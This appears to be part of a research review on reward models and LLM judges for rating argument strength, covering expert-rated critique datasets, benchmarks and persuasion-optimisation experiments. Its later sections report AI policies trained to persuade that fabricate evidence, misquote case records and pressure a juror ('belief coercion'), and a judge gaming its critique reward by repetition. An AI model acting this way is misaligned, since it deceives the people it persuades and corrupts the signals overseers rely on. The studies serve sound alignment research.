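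Scorers trained on this data can agree closely with each other without matching people closely. Zelch and colleagues rebuilt IBM's scoring model after the company withdrew it. Both versions correlated at only a little over 0.5 with the human scores on IBM's test arguments. On about 1,100 sentences from other debate sites, the two versions correlated with each other at 0.90, and both had trouble recognising sentences that contained no argument.

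### What readers bring to an argument

Raters' opinions affect their scores even when they are explicitly asked to rate an argument's strength. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge had people rate the strength of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even though the researchers had urged them to be even-handed. They came up with objections to the arguments they disliked and uncritically accepted the ones they agreed with.

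Some of this may be reasonable, because someone who believes a conclusion usually also believes more of the premises offered for it, and may know of good reasons to doubt those offered against it. This reason is weaker for ratings of relevance and sufficiency, where the rater is supposed to take the premises as given. A developer who wants labels for the inference should therefore ask about it separately.

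In their 2024 review, Wachsmuth and colleagues read two studies as evidence that the audience often matters more for persuasion than the language does. Lukin and colleagues (2017) studied how emotional and factual arguments worked on people with different personalities. Durmus and Cardie (2018) modelled the political and religious ideology of debate audiences, using people's stances on a range of controversial topics. Both studies measured persuasion, so they don't show that careful raters would disagree about an argument's strength.

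Ratings also depend on surface features such as length, which predicts them well enough that some dataset builders control for it. Ivanova and colleagues report that scores in one large dataset peaked for arguments of 210 to 270 characters, perhaps because shorter ones contain too little information and longer ones lose the reader's attention. They also cite an experiment by Dorton and colleagues with Toulmin's model, a scheme for laying out a claim, its grounds and the rule that connects them. Readers found arguments built on the scheme less clear and much less agreeable. If that holds generally, training a policy on approval would reward it for not spelling out its reasoning.

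Tone can affect ratings even when raters are asked to mark errors instead of giving preferences. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used language models to produce answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then had people mark the faults in each answer. Raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than those answers contained. P, which says the figures "prove" the user's claim, would benefit from this effect, and Q, which raises a doubt, could be hurt by it.

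### Rating a critique instead of a conclusion

The labels closest to argument strength come from a small group of researchers who wanted to improve how language models reason about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Questions in these fields often have no answer key and no accepted method for finding the answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating arguments instead of conclusions, with each argument rated in the context of a text it attacks.

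Cooper and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true. Suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amount of good is infinite. People on both sides can still agree that this objection is sensible if Alice has overlooked the problem, and nearly irrelevant if she has restricted her claim to finite cases. As everyday evidence, Cooper and colleagues also note that few of the big debates in philosophy have ever been settled, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

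The 2025 version contains 442 positions, from one-line claims to long essays, and 951 critiques of them. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
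| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the critique |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Several of the rules exclude qualities that tend to win approval. Strength does not depend on how confident the critique sounds. An appeal to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject a view, has no strength. Adding bad points to a good one lowers correctness but usually does not change strength, so the rater has to find the best argument in the text and judge that.

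The product of strength and centrality measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position compelling should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. When the position is an argument, centrality measures how much of that argument's effect on belief would disappear. This is close to Hahn and Oaksford's "force". In the earlier speed-limit calculation, Q's comparison removed about nine tenths of the rise in probability that P's evidence had produced, so its product as a critique of P should be roughly 0.9.

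One item in the dataset shows how rating a critique's strength differs from checking whether it reaches the right verdict. The position is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because the premise only describes what someone believes. According to another, the second premise introduces the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, but three experts gave the first critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05 and the second 0.95 or 1. Claude Opus 4, a language model, gave the first critique 0.9.

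### How closely the experts agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Five other people supplied the remaining 512 ratings, with Caspar Oesterheld contributing the most, at 211. The labels are therefore largely one person's judgement, and their value depends on whether other careful people would rate the critiques similarly.

Raters could not see the source of a critique, except in some early cases, and they could not see each other's scores when they first rated it. A short item took 5 to 15 minutes on average. The announcement of the first release, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, mentions ratings that took more than half an hour, far more attention than a crowdworker can usually give. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the item and could add a revised score. The dataset keeps the original score too.

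Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted error:

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two raters' scores on that item. If the reference rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, only the overall and clarity scores count. The formula multiplies strength by centrality because raters often agree on how much damage a critique does but disagree on how much of it to attribute to each.

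Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 over 209 shared critiques. Two other raters differed from hers by 0.159 over 127 critiques and 0.151 over 103. GPT-5, the best language model tested, differed by 0.208. The human raters were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, but they had practice with the same rubric, and the measure also counts differences in how a model uses the scale.

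The team also had four to six people rate a random set of 52 critiques and then discuss their differences for seven or eight hours. They told raters to change a score only for reasons related to the argument, never just because others disagreed. Before discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. The earlier figures better reflect independent agreement, since people may converge for social reasons during such a long discussion, despite the instructions. The final average also includes each rater's own scores, so all these differences are slightly understated.

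Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text. Raters could differ over what a position concluded, or over whether its writer had already taken an objection into account. Q raises the same difficulty. If P means that the limit caused the whole fall, the comparison with other cities nearly refutes it, but if P means only that the limit helped, the comparison weakens it much less. After discussion, raters usually came within 0.3 of each other. They largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. An evidence-aware reward model needs this kind of agreement, but this is a single reported case.

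One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose legs the government removed at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second one unfree. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. When an argument appeals to intuition, raters have little else to judge it by, and their intuitions tend to match their views of the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

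### What language models make of these ratings

A model can score fairly well on this dataset partly by recognising who wrote each critique rather than judging its argument, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. When Cooper and colleagues tested models on ranking critiques of the same position, weighting each mistake by the gap in the human scores, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better. Letting a model reason at length before answering made no consistent difference, which the researchers tentatively attributed to reasoning training that concentrates on mathematics and code.

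The team has since expanded the dataset and renamed it LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that it contains 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so the dataset relies on her about as much as before. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the team estimates that a perfect judge would score about 85. The best models were still well below that in August 2026, and the team loosely expected them to start approaching it within about a year.

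Since the score uses only the overall rating, it can't show whether a model has learned to recognise strength, correctness or merely good writing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available language model, on critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any further training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. It may have mistaken fluency or confidence for quality. But the dataset's builders had also used LLM judges to select some of the model-written critiques, which favours critiques that fool such judges.

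After the researchers trained the model on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of these weak critiques a score that high. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, and kept its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques. So it had not just memorised phrases, though it could still be using another shallow cue that survives rewording. This is a working scorer trained on something much closer to argument strength than approval. The researchers did not train a policy to raise its scores, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem once someone does.

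### One correct label or several

All of this assumes that averaging raters' scores, or having raters talk until they agree, brings the label closer to a correct one. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* disputes this on the grounds that argument quality is unavoidably subjective, so several different ratings of one argument may all be valid. On this "perspectivist" view, researchers should keep each person's rating and build models that can represent the differences. An average erases minority views, and it may soon become outdated because a minority view can become the majority view.

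Of the 103 datasets the survey reviewed, only 24 come with individual ratings, and for 45 the creators say nothing about who the raters were. Only five used raters chosen to balance characteristics such as gender or political ideology. In three, the creators removed raters who disagreed with the others, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

Cooper and colleagues provide the best evidence for the other side. With fixed criteria, enough context and plenty of time, their raters mostly converged, and they did so by finding misreadings and overlooked points. If two people disagree because one misread the position, keeping both ratings as equally valid perspectives would preserve a mistake. The survey accepts that not all disagreement is subjective. As a middle course, Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest instructing language models with a theory of argument quality and a description of the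 setting, because models lack the information by default to determine which qualities matter most there. The criterion is then fixed for each use but can differ between uses.

The two sides are often discussing different qualities. The studies of personality, ideology and prior stance mostly measure persuasion, and the datasets in the survey pay particular attention to rhetorical effectiveness. The perspectivists seem clearly right about that quality, since an argument can move one audience and not another without either being in error. The survey extends the claim to logical quality less confidently, with the phrase "and even there". Cooper and colleagues' evidence concerns refutation, correctness and clarity, for which a single label looks more defensible. But the evidence comes from six people, several of them close collaborators, who may share blind spots that discussion among themselves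 would not expose. A better test would give the same rubric to raters with different training and politics, and measure how much they still disagreed after discussion. Keeping the individual ratings takes little effort in the meantime, and Cooper and colleagues already do so.

Neither side has much evidence about whether raters can judge the factual premises of an argument. The Dagstuhl experts scored acceptability by judging what deserves belief, not by checking sources. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, raters verify an empirical claim only where that is easy and otherwise rely on their own uninformed guess. A critique of P with an invented 18% figure could therefore score as well as one with the same figure taken from police records.

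## Tests of what existing reward models and LLM judges reward

A tester can check whether a scorer detects a flaw in an argument by adding the flaw and seeing whether the score drops. The usual test compares two answers that differ in only one feature, so any difference in score comes from that feature.

For example, a tester could make two copies of answer Q, which cites an 18% fall in accidents in cities with no new speed limit. The first copy adds headings and a more confident tone without changing the argument. The second keeps the tone but changes a few words to say that those cities *did* introduce the new limit, so the comparison no longer casts doubt on the user's claim. Suppose the scorer gives Q 1.0, the polished copy 1.6 and the broken copy 0.8. Polish then raises the score by 0.6, while breaking the argument lowers it by only 0.2. If the two effects add up, a copy that is both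 polished and broken would score 1.4, more than the original. This problem would never show up in a test set where the better arguments are also the more polished ones.

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard, because adding a reference also makes the answer longer, and a more assertive rewrite may delete a caveat the argument needed. With LLM judges, testers also have to swap the order of the answers, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

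### Early tests of agreement, evidence and references

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) on questions in which the user states a misconception. The model sometimes scored a well-written answer endorsing the misconception above a correct one, and so did some human raters. An endorsement and a correction have to make different claims, so the answers differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. The same problem affects Shapira and colleagues' later finding that public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

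For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and checked which page a model's answer followed. Models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question, while scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference. A page can match the question closely without containing any good evidence, so this kind of relevance is much weaker than the relevance of a premise to a conclusion.

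*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, found that references did matter. The study took pairs of answers and edited one of them, for instance by inserting an error or adding made-up references. Both human and LLM judges often overlooked the errors, and fake references won votes for answers whose content had not improved. References may have mattered in only one of the two studies because models answered a question from web pages in one and graded finished answers in the other. An evidence-aware reward model should pass both tests by giving credit for a reference that supports the claim and none for a reference that doesn't exist.

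Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, used similar pairs to train a scorer instead of testing one. They started with a small model trained only on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then added pairs built to illustrate principles such as relevance, truthfulness and grounding in evidence. For truthfulness, a language model split an answer into separate claims, altered each one in a believable way and recombined them into a false answer that reads like the original.

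On 500 difficult research questions, the upvote-only model agreed with the majority of human judges on 38.3% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The full model, trained on all the principles, agreed on 66.8%, slightly more than GPT-4 at 65.4%. The gap between the upvote-only and full models was larger on pairs in which one answer drew on relevant passages and the other on irrelevant ones. The upvote-only model picked the better-sourced answer 31% of the time, and the full model 93%, without seeing the passages. The full model had trained on pairs of this kind, but a version that hadn't still reached 82%.

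Some of this improvement probably has little to do with principles. People wrote the Stack Exchange answers, while language models wrote the answers in the research test. The upvote-only model gave ChatGPT's prose low scores even when people liked it. Adding relevance pairs, which also came from human answers, reduced agreement to 34.2%, and it rose to 56.5% only after the first model-written pairs were added. In addition, the 66.8% figure measures agreement with people's preferences, so it can't show that the model had learned to recognise strong arguments.

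### Separating substance from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used paired answers to test reward models more systematically. It presented each correct answer and a subtly wrong counterpart in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the hardest comparisons, which set a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one, even leading reward models scored slightly below chance on average. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrote test questions and answers in ways that should not change which answer is better. Even small changes often lowered accuracy considerably, so reward models' accuracy on ordinary tests depends partly on wording.

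*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 1,865 questions in six domains. In five of them, the scorer has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as an LLM judge, had the highest average at release, 77.2%. It scored 90.9% on safety but only 55.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and no other leading model did better on those.

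The factuality domain comes closest to testing evidence. Some of its wrong answers come from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the leading models, at 82.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.7%. Two language models labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues kept an answer only when both agreed, so an answer with an error that both missed would count as accurate. The domain also tests facts rather than inferences, and the mistake in P is in the inference from an accurate accident figure. None of the six domains directly tests inferences of that kind.

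The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions that have several equally good answers. If the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, and a reward model should score both well above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one of them. A similar test for arguments would use equally strong arguments that differ in tone, length or conclusion. A scorer that gave them very different scores would be responding to something other than strength.

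### Tests that use arguments

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks covering five skills. It scores four of the skills by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for a label combines how often the model is right when it gives that label with the share of the label's true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels, so a model cannot do well by always giving the most common one.

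GPT-4.1 was the best of the eleven models. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0.66 on identifying perspectives, 0.60 on finding the parts of arguments, 0.56 on classifying reasoning and 0.48 on assessing argument quality. Increasing model size helped less with assessing quality than with the other three skills, and Ajjour and colleagues conclude that assessing quality is the hardest skill for language models.

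The quality score only partly measures argument strength. One of its nine tasks uses IBM's arguments, which people had rated for use in a speech, another is to predict how controversial an argument is, and two concern whether and how a claim needs rewriting. The Dagstuhl experts' ratings of arguments are closer to what an evidence-aware reward model needs, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 when sorting those arguments into low, medium and high quality. People don't agree perfectly on such labels, so even an ideal judge would score below 1.

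Some of the reasoning tasks are also relevant, such as choosing which of two unstated assumptions would connect a reason to a claim, and identifying fallacies. GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 at detecting ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of an argument. These attacks are failures of relevance, but insults are easy to spot, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model detects subtler failures. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its overall reasoning score from 0.56 to 0.47. Across the models, Ajjour and colleagues traced many such errors to trouble with emotional language and to answers that didn't follow the instructions.

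*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested language models on seven tasks from scientific papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, was 86.0% accurate at deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, but only 49.5% accurate at deciding whether an author replying to a reviewer agrees, disputes the point or makes no argument.

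| Task | Model and score | Does the task concern strength? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the accurate answer out of four (Malik and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 82.9% accuracy | Only the truth of the claims |
| Rate an argument low, medium or high (Ajjour and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, F1 of 0.50 | Yes, mixed with other qualities |
| Detect an ad hominem attack (Ajjour and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, F1 of 0.87 | One kind of irrelevance |
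| Find and label the parts of arguments (Ajjour and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, F1 of 0.60 | No |
| Decide if evidence supports or refutes a claim (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona) | o3, 86.0% accuracy | The direction of support, not its degree |
| Find testable claims in grant abstracts (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona) | o3, 96.0% accuracy | No |
| Classify an author's reply to a reviewer (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona) | o3, 49.5% accuracy | No |

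The scores aren't comparable across rows because the measures and the number of possible labels differ. They are also for models from 2025. Newer models generally did better on Cooper and colleagues' ratings of critiques, so current models would probably do better on these tests too.

Accuracy can be badly misleading when one label dominates. In another of the scientific tasks, the model decides whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and about 98% of the sentences are irrelevant. o3 was 99.0% accurate but had an F1 of only 49.8 out of 100. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona also trained a small model on several rewards at once, including one for reasoning consistent with its answer. When they removed that reward, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 99.5% while F1 fell from 43.2 to 33.3, exactly the scores a model would get by calling every sentence irrelevant.

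### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write a critique before the verdict, so a tester can check the reasoning as well as the verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report that 20–30% of these models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34%) and RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model (44%), were above the reported range.

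In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. A human judge preferred the first because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the Revolution mostly on Louis XVI's weakness. The reward model also chose the first, but its explanation described both answers as factually correct and the first as better structured.

Such cases are common because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge finds the real flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on another 20%, for a total accuracy of 80%. A quarter of its correct verdicts will then have no good reason behind them. A guess is hardly ever right on a maths problem with thousands of possible answers. When Wang and colleagues ran the same check on maths, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

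The 20–30% estimate depends on what counts as flawed and is best treated as rough. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the main points in the model's critique and in a human's critique of the same pair, then measure how far they overlapped. This method was right on 45 of 49 hand-labelled examples, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The method would also count a critique as flawed for finding a real error that the human had missed.

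A judge can reach the right verdict on a fixed pair for the wrong reason. This becomes a problem when a policy is trained to write new answers that the judge prefers. Suppose a judge correctly prefers Q to P, but does so because Q contains more statistics. An accuracy test counts the verdict as correct, but a policy trained on this judge's verdicts can raise its reward by adding statistics, including irrelevant or invented ones. The test doesn't reveal this problem because the good and bad reasons favour the same answer in that pair, whereas training can reward answers that only the bad reason favours.

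Training the judge on verdicts alone can make this worse. For each pair, the algorithm samples several responses, each with a critique and a verdict, and compares their rewards with the group's average. It gives every word of a response the same credit, so a bad critique that happens to reach the right verdict becomes more likely. If every response reaches the right verdict, the rewards are all equal and training doesn't favor the better critiques.

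Wang and colleagues therefore reward the critique as well:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × (critique reward) if the verdict is right, with λ between 0 and 1

The critique reward is 1 if the F1 overlap with the human's main points is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the human named two faults, a critique that makes four points, including both faults, has an F1 of 0.67 and gets a reward of 1, while one that includes them among twenty points has an F1 of 0.18 and gets 0. The team had first rewarded only the share of the human's points that the critique covered, and the model learned to write far too many points.

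Human critiques are expensive, and only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had them. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the critique. They kept updating it during training, because its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed. In a smaller experiment, rewarding critiques only on the pairs that had human ones gave worse results than ignoring critiques.

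Rewarding critiques improved the 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks and raised its average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) The effect on a policy was clearer. Four LLM judges compared a policy trained with this reward model to one trained with a verdict-only version, and on average they preferred the first in 52% of comparisons and the second in 39%. The first policy's answers were also shorter, so its advantage didn't come from length.

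This method brings the judge's stated reasons closer to the raters' reasons, which may be poor. If a rater wrote that P was better because it was friendlier, the judge would earn the bonus for saying so. A version that took evidence into account would need critiques from people who had checked the evidence and the inference. The overlap measure also can't show that the critique determined the verdict, since a model could write sensible reasons and still choose by style.

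### What accuracy on fixed pairs can predict

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark predict a reward model's usefulness. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven other benchmarks, mostly of maths, code and factual knowledge. The models' average scores on the original benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on this task. So accuracy on fixed pairs predicts best-of-N performance well on such tasks, at least when the policy stays the same and N is modest. Nobody has shown that the correlation holds for arguments about disputed claims.

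Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different language model than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of questions. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient. They also cite work showing that results depend on how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

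Accuracy can also hide a rare but serious error. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain an invented reference, and a reward model ranks these above all other answers but orders every other pair correctly. It is right on at least 96% of random pairs. Yet best-of-16 selection returns an answer with an invented reference 28% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 87% of the time.

A tester who suspects a particular error can write pairs to expose it, and a reward model that fails on them is a poor choice for training. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is suitable, because the pairs cover only errors the tester thought of. Late in training, Wang and colleagues' judge began repeating the same critique, which raised its critique reward while its verdicts got worse. They added a check for repetition only after seeing this.

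## What happens when approval or persuasion is the reward

Training can expose errors in a reward that fixed tests miss. Several teams have optimised answers against rewards based on people's reactions, then checked how the evidence and reasoning in those answers changed. Their results are easy to misread because the teams did not all reward the same reaction.

### Preference, belief change and satisfaction

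A preference, the usual source of reward, is a choice between two answers. Researchers measure belief change by asking how strongly a reader holds a view before and after an argument, and taking the difference. Satisfaction is how the user who asked the question reacts, such as with a thumbs-up, a high rating or a return visit.

These rewards can favour opposite answers. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the new speed limit prevents accidents. A reward for satisfaction favours telling the sceptic they are right. If the designer wants people to support the limit, a reward for belief change favours whatever answer raises the sceptic's estimate most, by up to 90 percentage points. Neither reward depends on what the accident figures show.

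Some researchers ask raters whether an answer is correct, rather than whether they approve of it. That question is more closely tied to the evidence, but the rater's verdict is still only a belief. A policy can get more favourable verdicts by finding more right answers or by defending wrong ones more persuasively.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for belief change in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The team measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants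 and a control group that had no such conversation.

The team trained the reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's belief. At every turn, the policy wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This best-of-N selection did not change the policy itself.

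In the second experiment, which had 27,605 participants, the team applied this method to two of Meta's open Llama models whose chat training did not come from a commercial developer. Persuasion rose by 2.32 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, moved opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which roughly matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

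The team also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This training made the models' claims 4.89 points more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. Learning from persuasive conversations therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, which dropped when the system selected each reply for its predicted persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to "information density", the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models. A prompt that told models to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told them to be persuasive. Storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values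 and other techniques were less persuasive.

People seem to respond to evidence, which could help persuasion track argument strength, but the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The 500 conversations that the team's statistical model predicted would be most persuasive contained about 22 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one in the average conversation.

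The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product. When the team told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also weren't associated with greater persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. If participants mostly responded to how much evidence there seemed to be, rewarding belief change encourages a policy to supply more evidence but not to check it.

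Across prompts, each additional claim went with 0.30 points of extra persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect, so it was apparently also selecting for something else that persuades.

The accuracy figures come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but the 198 messages in that comparison all came from one version of GPT-4o, so the ratings of Llama's claims are less certain. A drop of 2.22 points is small. Nobody graded the inferences, so a reply full of true but irrelevant statistics would have counted as accurate. Choosing among 12 replies is also mild optimisation compared with training a policy.

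### A prosecutor trained to win

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained the policy itself, using records of 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. The policy plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction over three rounds, while another language model plays the juror. The juror does not have the list, and after each round it gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

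The policy's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to demand overwhelming proof. Because the list is fixed, an LLM auditor can check the prosecutor's claims against it and count those with no basis in the case.

The team trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although the prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest. The smaller model made up evidence more often with the harder audience, in nearly every game against the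 stubborn juror compared with 73% of games against the neutral one.

In one case, tried no later than 1913, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not on the list of evidence. It also cited surveillance video from a public house, though video did not exist then. It said the bag had been in a room only one defendant could enter, but according to the evidence, the key was on the outside of the door and another person admitted carrying the bag. It then told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%, a tactic Wei and colleagues call "belief coercion".

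Fabrication also increased in two settings the policies had not been trained on, one where a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient.

To find out what the reward favoured, the team examined 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies. It classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, including fabrication, misquoting the evidence, threats and misstating the burden of proof. After removing average differences between cases, prompts and policies, it correlated each strategy with the juror's final belief. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, but logical appeals also correlated with larger shifts in belief. Correlations cannot show which strategies persuaded the juror, but these suggest that both good arguments and invented evidence earned reward. Training could therefore converge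 on whichever was easier to find.

Fabrication seems to have helped the prosecutor here, although it did not help in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with people. The juror's prompt includes the claim that the evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", which may explain much of the difference. A juror that believes this will treat an invented confession as a real one. The fixed list may also matter, because a prosecutor who has used all of it can only add evidence by making it up, whereas a chatbot discussing immigration can usually find another true fact.

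The juror's credulity makes the experiment a less realistic model of human persuasion but more relevant to reward model design. A reward model that scored only argument strength would also accept premises without checking them, and could give full marks to an argument based on invented evidence.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the policies could recognise their own fabrications. They collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked the policies from each stage whether the claims were facts about the case. Claims from late in training were the easiest to recognise as false, perhaps because they were more blatant. But later policies were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same claims, and all of them did worse when asked mid-trial, in the role of prosecutor. Some of the fabrication may therefore be deception, but some seems to occur because the policy fails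 to track what is on the list.

### Remedies for the fabricating prosecutor

The team tried several remedies, all against the stubborn juror. First, they used a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. Second, they had the policy start by imitating 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. These games came either from the policy's own starting model or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. Third, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found in a game. Since the stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, using three of these strategies would cancel the largest possible gain.

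| Remedy | Misaligned strategies per game (4B, 8B) | Durability or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Down 6.2%, 13.8% before training | Faded during training |
| Rules, then imitating its own clean games | Down 19.2%, 27.2% before training | Faded during training |
| Rules, then imitating GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Down 45.1%, 16.4% before training | Mostly faded, with some benefit left |
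| Rules and penalties | Down 56.7%, 55.3% after 200 steps | Belief shift grew by only 27.3%, 26.0% |
| Rules, imitating GPT-5.4-mini, and penalties | Down 72.1%, 60.5% after 200 steps | Belief shift grew by 31.0%, 48.5% |
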